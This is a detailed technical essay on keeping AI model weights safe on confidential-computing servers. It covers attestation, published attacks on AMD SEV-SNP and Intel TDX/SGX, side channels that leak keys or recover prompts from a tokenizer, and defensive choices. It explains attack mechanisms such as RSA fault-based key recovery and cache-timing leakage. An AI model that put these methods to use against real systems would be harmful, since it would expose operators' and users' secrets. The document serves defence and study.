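A measurement is useful only if the verifier knows the expected value, called the reference value. For SEV-SNP, the developer can calculate it from the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, startup files, settings and number of virtual processors. Three firmware versions, five kernels and four machine sizes already produce sixty possible values.

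The build must also be reproducible, so that the same source code always gives exactly the same file. A timestamp in one component is enough to change the measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend reproducible builds as a defense against an attacker who compromises the build computer and adds a back door that is absent from the audited source code. Several parties can detect the back door by building the enclave program separately and comparing the results.

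The developer controls the kernel and the serving program, but the cloud provider may supply the virtual machine's firmware. If the provider publishes neither the source code nor a reference value, the developer can't determine whether the firmware is safe. The developer could record the measurement of the first machine it rents and require the same value from then on. This would detect later changes, but if the first machine's firmware was malicious, the developer would keep approving it.

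TPMs had the same problem on personal computers, where nobody built a system for distributing reference values at scale. By December 2025, a working group of the IETF, which sets internet standards, had a ninth draft of a common format for these values, but few vendors were publishing any.

With identity blocks, the verifier can accept any virtual machine authorised with a particular signing key, so it doesn't need a list of every acceptable measurement. But anyone who steals that key can authorise a malicious program.

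### Machines that pass after a flaw is public

Even a correct verifier can approve a machine with a publicly known flaw. *SoK: SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, examined how this happened with SGX. A service could send an enclave's signed report to Intel's attestation server, which returned a status. "Trusted" meant the machine had fixes for all known problems, and "group out of date" meant it still needed an update.

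These updates reached users slowly because the fixes came with new versions of the motherboard's firmware, which each manufacturer had to test for each product. Across six manufacturers and six major vulnerabilities, van Schaik and colleagues found that manufacturers took about 52 days after disclosure to cover half their products. Intel therefore often delayed changing the status of unpatched machines, to give manufacturers and owners time to update.

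The researchers used one such delay to break the Secret Network, a blockchain that promised private transactions. Every participating server kept the same 32-byte master key in an SGX enclave. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' website, gives the sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Researchers privately report a flaw, ÆPIC Leak, to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
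| 1 October 2022 | The SGX.Fail team confirms that it affects the Secret Network |
| 4 October 2022 | The Secret Network stops registering new servers |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel begins requiring the fix for a trusted status |

Intel originally planned the last step for March 2023. For 112 days after the flaw became public, vulnerable machines could still pass Intel's check. The team bought an inexpensive PC with the flaw, registered it by following the ordinary instructions, and extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network's current chain began.

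An attacker only had to register a vulnerable machine before the network closed, and could then keep the protected copy of the key and extract it later. Similarly, once the broker has sent the key for model weights to a vulnerable machine, raising the minimum version doesn't take it back.

In a second case, PowerDVD, a program that plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, accepted machines despite a warning that they were out of date, because its maker couldn't expect every customer to update the motherboard's firmware. The researchers used a flaw that had been public for years to extract the attestation key from an old laptop processor. They could then sign their own reports, run PowerDVD's enclave outside SGX and obtain the disc decryption keys.

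Van Schaik and colleagues describe a tradeoff between security and usability, because a verifier strict enough to reject machines with known flaws also rejects honest customers whose machines are updated slowly. The choice should be easier for the example developer, which rents professionally managed servers and can move to another provider. The developer should set its own minimum versions as soon as a flaw becomes public, without waiting for the chip maker to change a machine's status. Some rented servers may then be unable to start the model until the operator updates them.

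### Flaws in microcode

Google's security researchers found a flaw, CVE-2024-56161, in how AMD processors check the signature on microcode. Someone with administrator rights on the host could use it to load malicious microcode and so undermine the processor on which SEV-SNP depends. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4*, Google reported the flaw in September 2024, AMD fixed it in December, and the public learned of it in February 2025. It affected four families of server processors, including Milan and its successor, Genoa.

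Because this flaw didn't expose the root seed, AMD could repair it. AMD issued new microcode, along with new SEV firmware for some machines, and a virtual machine can confirm the fix in its attestation report. A verifier can then reject unrepaired machines by raising the minimum version it accepts. The minimum needs regular review. In August 2025, an AMD bulletin for embedded processors listed another flaw in microcode loading (AMD, 2025).

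An attacker who controls a chip's microcode can also extract keys stored in its hardware. In March 2026 Ermolov, a hardware security researcher, used his own microcode to extract the SGX Global Wrapping Key from Intel's Gemini Lake consumer chip. This key encrypts other keys and is stored in the chip's fuses, so Intel can't change it with an update. The result doesn't show that the method works on Intel's server processors. But a verifier should accept only the processor models that the developer rents, so that a compromised consumer chip can't be used in place of a server.

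Attackers have other ways to defeat attestation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that forged reports by interfering with how the processor routes memory during startup. Researchers quoted by The Hacker News say attackers have also taken signing keys from the memory bus of fully updated machines.

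### A genuine report and the wrong machine

Services often combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, in what is called attested TLS. The program puts a hash of its TLS key in the attestation report. Asad and colleagues write that this lets the verifier conclude that the connection ends inside the attested virtual machine.

Recent research challenges this conclusion. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Register, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert such a connection to a compromised machine. The client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems include Meta's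 Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity.

Attestation identifies the software but not the particular server the client meant to reach. Swami (2017) raised a related problem in *SGX Remote Attestation Is Not Sufficient*, arguing that attestation is necessary but not sufficient because cryptographic protocols that are secure separately can become insecure when combined.

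The key broker encrypts the weights' key a second time, using the public key in the report, which provides some protection. If an attacker diverts only the connection, the compromised machine receives a message it can't decrypt. This protection fails if the attacker also has the program's private key or can forge the report. The developer should therefore not send the weights' key over attested TLS without the second encryption.

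### Remedies and their limits

Checking attestations independently of the cloud provider removes a conflict of interest. If the provider runs both the server and the verifier, an intruder in its systems may be able to approve a machine that should fail the check. Intel sells a separate verification service, Trust Authority, and a developer that runs its own broker can check attestations itself. But an independent verifier receives the same report as any other, so it cannot recognise a forgery signed with a chip's real key.

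Public logs make it harder to use secret versions of a program. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests from Apple devices. Apple publishes every production build in a public log, and the devices connect only to servers whose measurements appear there. Outsiders can inspect each build and would notice if Apple added one for a particular target. This mainly protects users, since a model developer approves its own builds. The developer could still use a log to detect an employee who quietly approves an extra build. A log doesn't protect against an undiscovered flaw in an approved build or the theft of the chip's signing key.

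A proof of location, showing that the reporting chip is in the intended data centre, would address diverted connections and stolen chip keys more directly. TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* describes one proposal, in which the cloud provider checks the chip's key against a list of its own machines whenever a customer requests attestation. This would expose a thief using a processor bought elsewhere. Robert Buhren, who had extracted AMD keys through physical attacks, confirmed that the workaround would work, but stressed that it didn't fix the original vulnerability and required customers to trust the provider.

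A hostile provider could put a compromised chip on the list or confirm a false location. The developer could keep its own list if someone it trusts recorded the chips' identities when the servers were installed. Reports signed with a VCEK include the chip's identity, which the broker can compare with this list. However, some providers don't want customers to recognise individual machines, so they use an alternative signing key, the VLEK, whose certificate doesn't identify the chip. A developer that wants to restrict its weights to particular servers should require VCEK signatures in the rental contract. Even then, the list establishes only which chip's key signed the report, and someone who has extracted that key can use it anywhere.

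## Guarding against the host's own software

The operator's software still runs the server after the key broker has accepted it. The processor stops the host from reading a confidential virtual machine, but the host keeps several powers because it needs them to share the server among customers. It boots the machine, configures its chips, allocates memory and can move a virtual machine's pages. It also decides when each virtual machine runs and on which core, and it delivers interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current task to deal with a timer or a device. The attacks in this section abuse these powers.

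A rogue administrator has all of them from the start, but a co-tenant would first have to break out of its own virtual machine. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) describes a flaw that could help a co-tenant do so. On AMD servers that use KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, a virtual machine that runs its own hypervisor can reach the host's memory. Operators can block the flaw with one setting until they install a fixed kernel. A co-tenant who took over the host this way could try any attack that needs only control of the hypervisor, but some of the attacks below also require modified boot firmware.

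### Start-up

SEVered, a 2018 attack on AMD's original SEV, exploited the host's control over memory. The hypervisor repeatedly requested a file from a web server inside the virtual machine while changing which physical page the file's address mapped to. The web server then sent out other parts of the virtual machine's memory, unencrypted.

SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of every page. The table is too large to keep on the chip, so it is stored in ordinary memory, where its own entries stop the hypervisor from overwriting it. Those entries don't exist when the machine starts, so AMD has the security processor fill in the table before any confidential virtual machine runs. Researchers at ETH Zurich have found three ways to compromise this step.

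The first, *RMPocalypse* (2025), exploits a gap in the protection during setup. While the security processor fills in the table, the main cores can still write to part of it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a single write was enough and that the attack always succeeded. One write can be enough because some of the table's entries protect the table's own pages. If those entries are wrong, the hypervisor can change the rest later.

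Fabricked, made public in April 2026, makes the security processor's writes disappear. AMD builds its server processors from several small chips joined by Infinity Fabric. Routing rules in the fabric determine whether a request for an address goes to memory or to a device. The security processor sets the rules for memory, and the boot firmware sets those for devices, since the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached.

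*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) combines two weaknesses in this arrangement. The boot firmware is supposed to send the security processor a request to lock the routing rules, but malicious firmware can omit it. Also, when the security processor accesses memory, the fabric applies the device rules before the memory rules, contrary to AMD's documentation. A host can therefore assign the table's addresses to a device, so the security processor's entries never reach memory. The table stays full of zeros, but start-up still reports success.

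Mior exploits a separate flaw. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers redirected the security processor's writes into the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They chose a card because they believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card can return the values it received. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table was never filled in, including the entry that protects the table itself.

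| | RMPocalypse | Fabricked | Mior |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The host writes to the table during setup | The security processor's writes are lost | The security processor's writes go to a device |
| What the attacker controls | Hypervisor | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device with memory |
| Processors | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Zen 5; AMD also issued fixes for Zen 3 and 4 | One Zen 5 model, the EPYC 9135; Zen 3 and 4 untested |
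| Success rate | 100 percent | 100 percent | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts |

(Zen 3, 4 and 5 are AMD's core designs. The matching server processors are Milan, Genoa and Turin.)

AMD explicitly treats the boot firmware as untrusted, so an attack that modifies it is still one that SEV-SNP promises to prevent. The graphics card is a small obstacle, since an operator can install any card it likes in its own server, and XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, calls the attack software-only.

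All three attacks led to the same two results, either of which would expose the example developer's weights. In the first, the broker receives an attestation report showing that debug mode is off and sends the key. After the virtual machine decrypts the weights, the host switches on debug mode and has the security processor decrypt the memory. In the second, the host copies the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The security processor then signs a report that describes the harmless program, and the broker sends the key to the malicious one.

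The previous sections recommended ciphertext hiding for SEV-SNP. It was switched on in Mior's tests but made no difference, because the security processor returns decrypted memory.

Checking firmware versions should still help against these forgeries. The host falsifies the measurement, but the security processor signs the report with the key for the firmware that is running, so a broker that requires patched firmware will reject the vulnerable machine. BadFuse, the theft of the root seed from Milan chips, is worse in this respect because it lets an attacker forge the version too.

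### Memory on a running machine

A host can also attack the interconnect after the machine has started. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates such an attack using only a hypervisor. Components on the chip have privilege levels from 0, the highest, to 7. The security processor has level 0 and the hypervisor level 7, so the interconnect blocks the hypervisor from writing to certain internal control registers. But the hypervisor can choose the addresses of those registers and make them overlap with the memory of a virtual machine it created. When it then requests a routine operation on that memory, the security processor's write, which has level 0 privilege, goes to the control registers.

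Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a privileged component uses its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The team used it to switch off the checks that keep devices from accessing the memory of confidential virtual machines, so a device under the host's control could read and write that memory. The exploits took between 1 and 25 milliseconds on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors and succeeded every time. They required no knowledge of the victim's software.

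*STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack, which depends on the processor's caches. When a program changes a value, the new value may stay in the cache before it reaches memory. The hardware normally ensures that the security processor still reads the newest value. A malicious hypervisor can turn this off and then have the security processor move a page. The security processor copies the old contents from memory, and the virtual machine's latest changes are lost. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* notes that this requires precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde used it to read and write any memory inside a virtual machine that had passed attestation.

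Moving pages also gives the host more ciphertext to study. *Heracles* (2025) exploits the fact that a page is encrypted again, deterministically, each time it moves to a new address. An attacker who can get known data encrypted at an address can later move a secret page there and compare the two ciphertexts.

This makes it less reassuring that a serving program writes its weights only once, since the host can now collect many ciphertexts of the same block. But guessing the contents is still hard, because each 16-byte block contains sixteen of the example model's one-byte parameters, which allows 256<sup>16</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, combinations. Some weights are more likely than others, but the host still could not try enough combinations. Short secrets, or secrets next to data that the attacker supplies, are in more danger. Ciphertext hiding does help here, because it stops the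 host from reading the ciphertexts and comparing them.

### Changing a program's state without reading it

A host that can't read a virtual machine's data may still be able to make the machine compute with the wrong data. Researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, have demonstrated this twice.

CacheWarp (2023) made the processor discard changes that were in the cache but not yet in memory, so the program continued with an older value. Suppose a login program sets a variable to 0, meaning success, and changes it to 1 when the password turns out to be wrong. If the host discards the second write, the program accepts the wrong password. The attacker doesn't need to know what either value looks like in encrypted form.

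StackWarp, which the CISPA team disclosed in January 2026, changes a register instead. A program keeps temporary values in a part of memory called the stack, including the address where it continues after a function ends. The stack pointer holds the current position in the stack. AMD's processors have a circuit, the stack engine, that tracks changes to this pointer in advance to save time.

*StackWarp* exploits an undocumented bit that turns the stack engine on or off. Many processors run two programs at once on one core, as two hardware threads that share most of the core's circuits. Both threads also share the register that holds this bit, and the processor doesn't correctly update the engine's state for both when the bit changes. A host that runs its own code on one thread can therefore shift the stack pointer of a virtual machine on the other by an amount the host chooses. The virtual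 machine then reads the wrong value or continues at the wrong place in its program. The flaw affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5.

The researchers used this to recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature, as The Hacker News reports. A single error can reveal so much because of the way software usually computes RSA signatures. The public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. To save time, the software calculates the signature once modulo p (keeping only the remainder after division by p) and once modulo q, then combines the halves. If an error affects only the first half, the signature s is still correct modulo q. For a message m and the public exponent e, the number

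s<sup>e</sup> − m

is then divisible by q but not by p. Its greatest common divisor with N is q, and dividing N by q gives p.

For example, if p = 5, q = 11, N = 55, e = 3 and the message is 2, the correct signature is 18, because 18<sup>3</sup> is 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. If an error changes the half modulo 5 from 3 to 4, the combined signature becomes 29, and 29<sup>3</sup> − 2 is 24,387. The greatest common factor of 24,387 and 55 is 11, so the attacker has found q.

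The team also got past password checks and ran code in the kernel of the virtual machine's operating system. This result matters more for weights because the kernel can read everything in the virtual machine's memory, including weights on their way to the GPUs.

StackWarp needs the sibling hardware thread, so turning off multithreading blocks it. Ruiyi Zhang, one of the researchers, recommends this for virtual machines with particularly high integrity requirements. Giersfeld and colleagues explain that the owner of an SEV-SNP virtual machine can choose whether it runs with multithreading, and that the attestation report shows the choice. The example developer can therefore check the setting without trusting the operator. Since the GPUs do most of the computation in serving a model, the developer may lose little speed by forbidding multithreading.

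### Interrupts at the wrong moment

An interrupt makes the processor pause a program and run a short routine called a handler. Most handlers restore the program's registers before it resumes. Heckler and WeSee, which Schlüter, Shinde and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2024, use handlers that leave some of them changed.

Heckler uses interrupt 128, an old way for programs to call the Linux kernel. The interrupt's handler returns the result of the call in a register. If the host sends the interrupt when no program has made a call, the result overwrites whatever the register held. By timing the interrupt, Heckler changed the outcome of password checks in OpenSSH, the usual program for remote login, and in sudo, which grants administrator rights. The attack worked under both SEV-SNP and TDX.

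The WeSee attack is specific to AMD. A virtual machine under SEV-SNP sometimes needs the hypervisor to help carry out an instruction, for example to communicate with a device. The processor then raises a special exception, and the virtual machine's handler copies the necessary register values into memory that the host can read, or copies the host's response back. WeSee's hypervisor triggered this exception when no instruction required it. The handler carried out the exchange anyway, which let the researchers read and write the virtual machine's kernel memory. TDX has a similar exception, but its design doesn't let the hypervisor inject it.

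AMD treated both Heckler and WeSee as flaws in Linux, and the Linux developers fixed them in kernel versions 6.6.7 and 6.9 respectively. The example developer chooses the kernel, so they can apply the fixes without waiting for a server manufacturer. The fixes are also visible in the measurement.

### Why Intel's list is shorter

Of these attacks, only Heckler also worked on TDX, but this does not necessarily mean TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues report that they also considered Intel's interconnect but found the analysis infeasible, because the mechanism that checks its configuration is proprietary and undocumented. They studied AMD because it had published documentation and reference code. RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BREAKFAST, Staleus and Mior all come from ETH Zurich and share many authors, so AMD's longer list partly reflects which systems that group could analyze.

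Closer study of Intel's design has found flaws too, as Google's review of TDX did.

One difference in design may favour Intel. According to Schlüter and colleagues, Intel supplies signed software for each type of motherboard to support TDX and server SGX. AMD lets the motherboard's maker set many of the fabric's registers almost freely and has the security processor check the result. Fabricked and Mior both got around those checks. Intel's approach leaves the host less to misconfigure, but outsiders can't easily verify that its checks are complete. The shorter list of known attacks on TDX is mainly evidence of less study, and is by itself a poor reason to choose TDX.

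### AMD's ratings and fixes

AMD rates flaws in its products on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Most of the ratings are moderate, and CacheWarp received 6.5.

| Attack | AMD's rating | Fix sent out | Attack made public | Sign of the fix in an attestation report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | 5.9 | By October 2025 | October 2025 | Fabricked's minimum version should cover it, since that fix came later |
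| Fabricked | 5.9 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | April 2026 | Minimum SEV firmware version; on Milan also a mitigation bit |
| BREAKFAST | 8.5 and 5.9 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | May 2026 | Minimum bootloader version on Genoa; minimum version of a component called TEE on Turin |
| Staleus | 4.0 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | June 2026 | AMD lists none |
| StackWarp | 4.6 | July and October 2025 | January 2026 | Minimum microcode version |

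These scores are a bad guide for a developer trying to protect model weights. They are lower when an attack requires administrator rights on the host. That is reasonable for an ordinary server, but confidential computing assumes the attacker already has those rights.

The scores also leave out much of what researchers achieved. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates Fabricked as causing a high loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues could use it to read a virtual machine's memory. The rating for Staleus has the same gap. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* also lists no loss of confidentiality for StackWarp, which recovered a private key. An attacker who can change the right value can often then read data, but the ratings don't include this second step. Only the 8.5 for BREAKFAST includes a loss of confidentiality,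 and AMD (2026) also warns that an attacker might use it to run code on the security processor itself.

A verifier has no official value to check for Staleus. Its fix came in the same firmware packages as the fixes for Fabricked and BREAKFAST, so a machine that meets the minimum versions for both probably has the Staleus fix too. The SEV firmware version alone is weaker evidence, because Shen and Qin explain that a host can load new SEV firmware into a running machine without installing the rest of the package. The developer should therefore require both sets of minimum versions and ask the operator which package it installed.

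### From report to repaired server

AMD has usually had a fix ready before an attack became public. Researchers reported BREAKFAST on 26 September 2025, and the first firmware reached server makers 61 days later. Fabricked took three to four months from the report in August 2025. RMPocalypse took longer. Researchers reported it on 3 February 2025, and AMD disclosed it 252 days later, on 13 October.

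Server makers then have to adapt the firmware to their products, and operators have to install it, which for many of these fixes means restarting a server that customers are using. Delaying the public announcement gives them time to do this. They received the fix for Fabricked about four months before the announcement.

The same secrecy delays updates to the customer's verifier. AMD published the minimum firmware versions for Fabricked on 14 April 2026. A broker that waited for this bulletin would have kept accepting vulnerable machines for 139 days after the first fix came out. The example developer can avoid most of this delay by requiring the newest firmware its provider can install, even if AMD has not announced a reason for it.

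Some operators may take much longer. Debian's *CVE-2025-29943*, the Linux distribution's own record for StackWarp, still listed the microcode packages in its stable releases as vulnerable in November 2026, more than a year after AMD's second microcode release. Debian's *CVE-2025-0033* shows the same for RMPocalypse. Installing the distribution's ordinary updates therefore isn't enough. Operators can also get microcode from their server makers, so these records don't prove that any particular cloud is exposed.

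The Mior attack was published before the fix was complete. AMD lists SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026, but the accompanying platform firmware had not shipped when The Hacker News described the attack on 13 November. AMD planned to send it to server makers in December, and they must then adapt it, so Turin servers are unlikely to have the full fix before 2027. A developer who puts weights on a Turin server before it has the full fix has to rely on the operator to keep attackers out of the boot firmware, even though SEV-SNP was designed so that customers wouldn't have to trust that firmware.

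## Guarding against leaks through shared processor hardware

Even on a fully patched server, the protected virtual machine and the host's software run on the same chip. They share its caches and memory controllers, and sometimes the circuits of a single core. The host can infer secrets by measuring how the virtual machine's activity affects these shared parts. This kind of side channel breaks none of the access rules that SEV-SNP and TDX enforce, so their page ownership checks don't stop it. A co-tenant can also use a few side channels.

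### How a table lookup reveals a key

A cache keeps copies of recently used memory close to the processor's cores, in lines of 64 bytes. Reading a cached line is much faster than fetching it from the memory modules. Anyone who can measure that difference can find out which lines another program has used.

The usual demonstration is an old way of programming AES, in which the program looks up values in a table of 256 entries. Each entry has 4 bytes, so sixteen entries fit in a line and the table fills sixteen lines. In the first round, the program combines a byte of input p with a byte of the key k and reads entry p ⊕ k. Suppose the observer knows that p is 81, while k is secretly 58:

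| | Decimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Input byte p | 81 | 0101 0001 |
| Key byte k | 58 | 0011 1010 |
| Table entry p ⊕ k | 107 | 0110 1011 |

The first four bits of the entry number give the cache line, in this case 0110, or line 6. The observer learns only that the program used line 6. But 0110 ⊕ 0101 is 0011, the first four bits of the key byte, so k must lie between 48 and 63, which leaves 16 possibilities instead of 256. The same measurement on all sixteen bytes of a 128-bit key reveals 64 of its bits.

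An attacker can detect a victim's cache use without access to the victim's memory. In a method called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, waits for the victim to run, and then times reads of that data. A slow read means the victim's data has displaced the attacker's.

### Page-fault traces

The host can also track which memory pages a program uses. It marks a page as unavailable, and when the virtual machine tries to use that page, the processor stops the virtual machine and reports the address to the host. The host records the address, makes the page available again and blocks the others. Repeating this gives the host an exact list of the pages the program used, in order. Only the host can do this, because a co-tenant can't control another customer's page tables.

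Under SGX and SEV-SNP, the host edits the page permissions itself. TDX keeps the page tables for private memory in the TDX module, which should have ended the attack, but the module still lets the host block and unblock pages by command. The host needs these commands to swap memory or move a trust domain to another server. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used them to get the same list of pages. TDX has no setting that turns the commands off, even for a trust domain that will never move.

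A page holds 4 kilobytes, so a trace of page accesses is coarse, but it can still reveal private data. Wilke cites earlier work that extracted information about pictures from an image decoder's page accesses. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) combines page traces with single-stepping to recover code in WebAssembly, a portable program format, from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. This attack matters to a developer who wants to hide the serving program as well as the weights.

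### Cache timing on TDX

Hornetz and colleagues found a more precise signal in the cache. When the host reads a trust domain's private memory, it gets only a fixed pattern, but the time the read takes depends on how the trust domain has used that cache line. On the team's Xeon processors, a read took about 350 cycles if the trust domain had not used the line. On one model, it took over 150 cycles more if the trust domain had read the line, and longer still if the trust domain had written to it. The read is slower because the cache can't hold the same line under two encryption key numbers, so the processor first has to evict the trust domain's copy.

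The host can take this measurement from any core. It can also avoid timers by performing the read inside a hardware transaction, a group of memory operations that the processor cancels if they conflict with other activity. If the trust domain's data is in the core's innermost cache, the transaction fails.

The team tested these methods on the AES table, running 1,000 attacks with each. Transactions needed 100 encryptions for each value of the input byte and 89 milliseconds to identify the expected bits of the key byte, and succeeded every time. Ordinary timing needed 2,000 encryptions per value and 1.84 seconds, and succeeded 99.4 percent of the time. OpenSSL, the cryptographic library they attacked, disables this version of AES by default, so the test measures signal quality rather than a weakness in current encryption.

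### Rebuilding prompts from a tokenizer

The team's tool, TDXRay, combines page traces with cache measurements. The team used it on a tokenizer, a non-cryptographic program that converts a prompt into numbers so that a language model can process it. The tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a hash map, a table that sorts entries into numbered buckets. In the team's example, it looks for "Hello" in bucket 2,813, where it passes the entry for "PAINT" and stops at "Hello". Anyone who can see which entries the tokenizer accessed and where it stopped can work out the word.

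The attack has two stages:

1. The host finds out where the vocabulary is in memory. It sends prompts of its own that repeat a chosen token ten times, then twenty times, and looks for pages whose use doubles. For the model Llama 3.2, the 128,256 tokens were spread over 2,175 pages, and locating them took about six hours. The layout then stays the same until the serving program restarts.
2. When a user sends a prompt, the host records the pages and cache lines that the tokenizer uses. The raw result contains extra fragments, because the tokenizer tries many combinations of letters, so the team had another language model pick out the original text.

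The team tried this on 500 questions from a public dataset, recording each only once. With Llama 3.2, the recovered text was on average 91.5 percent similar to the original, measured by how many characters would have to change, and the attack recovered 287 questions perfectly. With Gemma 3, the figures were 94.2 percent and 316. In a second test with 500 invented customer profiles, the attack recovered complete credit card details from 79.2 percent of the prompts with Llama and 93.6 percent with Gemma.

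The attacker must control the host's kernel or hypervisor. Hornetz and colleagues point out that a confidential GPU doesn't protect against this attack, because the tokenizer runs on the server's main processor. The attacker also has to know the tokenizer's vocabulary, which is usually public for models derived from open ones. A developer with a private vocabulary would be harder to attack this way.

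The success rates apply only if the first stage has worked. The test victim was a small trust domain with a single virtual processor, running models of one billion parameters in llama.cpp. A commercial server converts many prompts at once on several cores, which would mix their traces. The team didn't test how far this would reduce accuracy, so the results show that the method works but not how well it would work on the example developer's server. The attack threatens the data owner, because the tokenizer handles users' text and the vocabulary but never touches the weights.

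### Single-stepping

The host can interrupt a virtual machine after every instruction and take a page or cache measurement each time, which removes most of the noise. It can also count the instructions. For example, if a program works through a secret key bit by bit, using 20 instructions for a 0 and 35 for a 1, counts of 35, 20, 35 and 35 reveal the bits 1011.

SEV-SNP has no built-in defence against single-stepping, and a public software framework, SEV-Step, makes the attack fairly easy. The TDX module, by contrast, checks for signs of single-stepping and, if it finds them, switches to a mode that makes the number of instructions between interruptions unpredictable.

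*TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) described two flaws in this defence. The first let the host avoid detection, so the protective mode never started. The second was in the protective mode itself, which still let the host work out how many instructions had run. Wilke's thesis reports that the attacks leaked keys from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and wolfSSL.

Version 1.5.06 of Intel's TDX module stopped all single-stepping attacks known at the time. *TDXploit* then revived them with an accuracy above 99.99 percent, which was higher than without the defence. It used a trust domain controlled by the attacker to recover the defence's internal state and predict its behaviour. A hostile host can easily create such a trust domain, so a developer shouldn't rely on a minimum module version to prevent single-stepping.

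### Contention inside a core

When a core runs two hardware threads, they compete for its execution ports, the circuits that perform additions, multiplications and other operations. A program on one thread can time its own multiplications to detect when the other thread is multiplying too. An attack called PortPrint used such timing patterns to recognise what was running under SGX, SEV and TDX.

To use this channel, an attacker must run code on the other thread of the victim's core. A host can always arrange that, but a co-tenant can do it only if the operator lets two customers share a core. The attacker learns which kinds of operation the victim performs and when, and so can recover a key only if the sequence of operations depends on it.

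### Ciphertext that changes

Programmers of cryptographic software have long known about most of these channels. Their main defence is constant-time code, which performs the same operations and uses the same addresses whatever the secret is. For example, cryptographic code often has to swap two values if a secret bit is 1. A constant-time version always writes to both locations, and if the bit is 0, it writes the old values back. Page traces, cache timing and instruction counts are therefore the same whether the bit is 0 or 1.

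Under deterministic encryption, however, the ciphertext at both locations stays the same if the bit is 0 and changes if it is 1, so a hypervisor that can read the ciphertext learns the bit.

CipherLeaks, published in 2021, was the first attack to exploit this on AMD's SEV. It monitored the encrypted registers that the processor saves whenever a virtual machine pauses, and recovered private keys from constant-time code in OpenSSL. Wilke and other researchers later showed that the problem extends to ordinary memory. They developed a software fix for registers that the guest's kernel saves, and others built tools that protect programs automatically.

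Researchers have recovered model weights by watching ciphertext, although cryptographic keys are a much easier target. Ciphertext hiding stops this attack on new AMD processors, and TDX and server SGX aren't exposed to it.

### Data the processor should never have used

Processors save time by starting work on an instruction before checking whether it is allowed or needed, then discarding the result if it isn't. The discarded work can still leave traces in the cache or affect the timing of other instructions. Transient execution attacks use these effects and can expose data directly, even if the victim's code is constant-time.

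In 2018, the Foreshadow attack read the memory of SGX enclaves by exploiting a flaw in Intel processors. When a program used an address whose page was marked as absent, affected processors briefly passed on data from the core's innermost cache before raising an error. The attack used this flaw to extract the keys that Intel's own enclave used to sign attestations. A related flaw let an ordinary virtual machine read data that other software, including other customers' virtual machines, had left in the same cache.

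Downfall, a 2023 attack, used an instruction that gathers scattered values from memory. On several generations of Intel processors, the instruction could pick up data that another program on the same core had left in an internal buffer. The attack worked across virtual machines and against SGX. Intel fixed the flaw with new microcode and warned that some workloads could run up to 50 percent slower. Processors with TDX are too new to have either flaw.

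Skyfall, made public in November 2026, affects AMD's current design. The innermost cache can hold a given line in any of several places. To avoid searching them all, the processor predicts the place from a short hash of the address and checks the full address afterwards. Two different addresses can have the same hash. According to *SKYFALL*, the researchers' own summary, AMD also computes this hash for physical addresses, so an attacker can choose an address of its own whose hash matches that of protected data. The processor then briefly uses the protected data.

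The hypervisor gets a virtual machine's secrets into the cache by deliberately making the virtual machine fail to start. According to The Hacker News, the processor has already loaded part of the virtual machine's saved state when the start fails, and it then skips the usual cleanup. The team, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

To extract the key, the researchers changed the guest's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker couldn't make this change without altering the measurement. The researchers say a hypervisor could instead use SEV-Step to advance the virtual machine until the key reaches the registers. This is plausible because single-stepping works on SEV-SNP, but the reported test didn't include it. The example developer's program would give an attacker many opportunities, because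 it uses the weights' key repeatedly while decrypting a terabyte.

AMD lists a microcode update against the Skyfall attack, dated 12 August 2026, and planned to send the matching platform firmware to server makers in November. The attack requires control of the hypervisor, so a co-tenant cannot carry it out.

### What a co-tenant can do

| Attack | Who can mount it | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
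| Foreshadow (2018) | Host against SGX; a related flaw worked from an ordinary virtual machine | Enclave memory, attestation keys |
| CipherLeaks (2021) | Hypervisor | Private keys from constant-time code |
| Downfall (2023) | Any program on the same core | Data from other programs, virtual machines and SGX |
| TDXdown (2024) | Host | Keys from OpenSSL and wolfSSL |
| VMScape (2025) | Ordinary virtual machine | Data belonging to the host |
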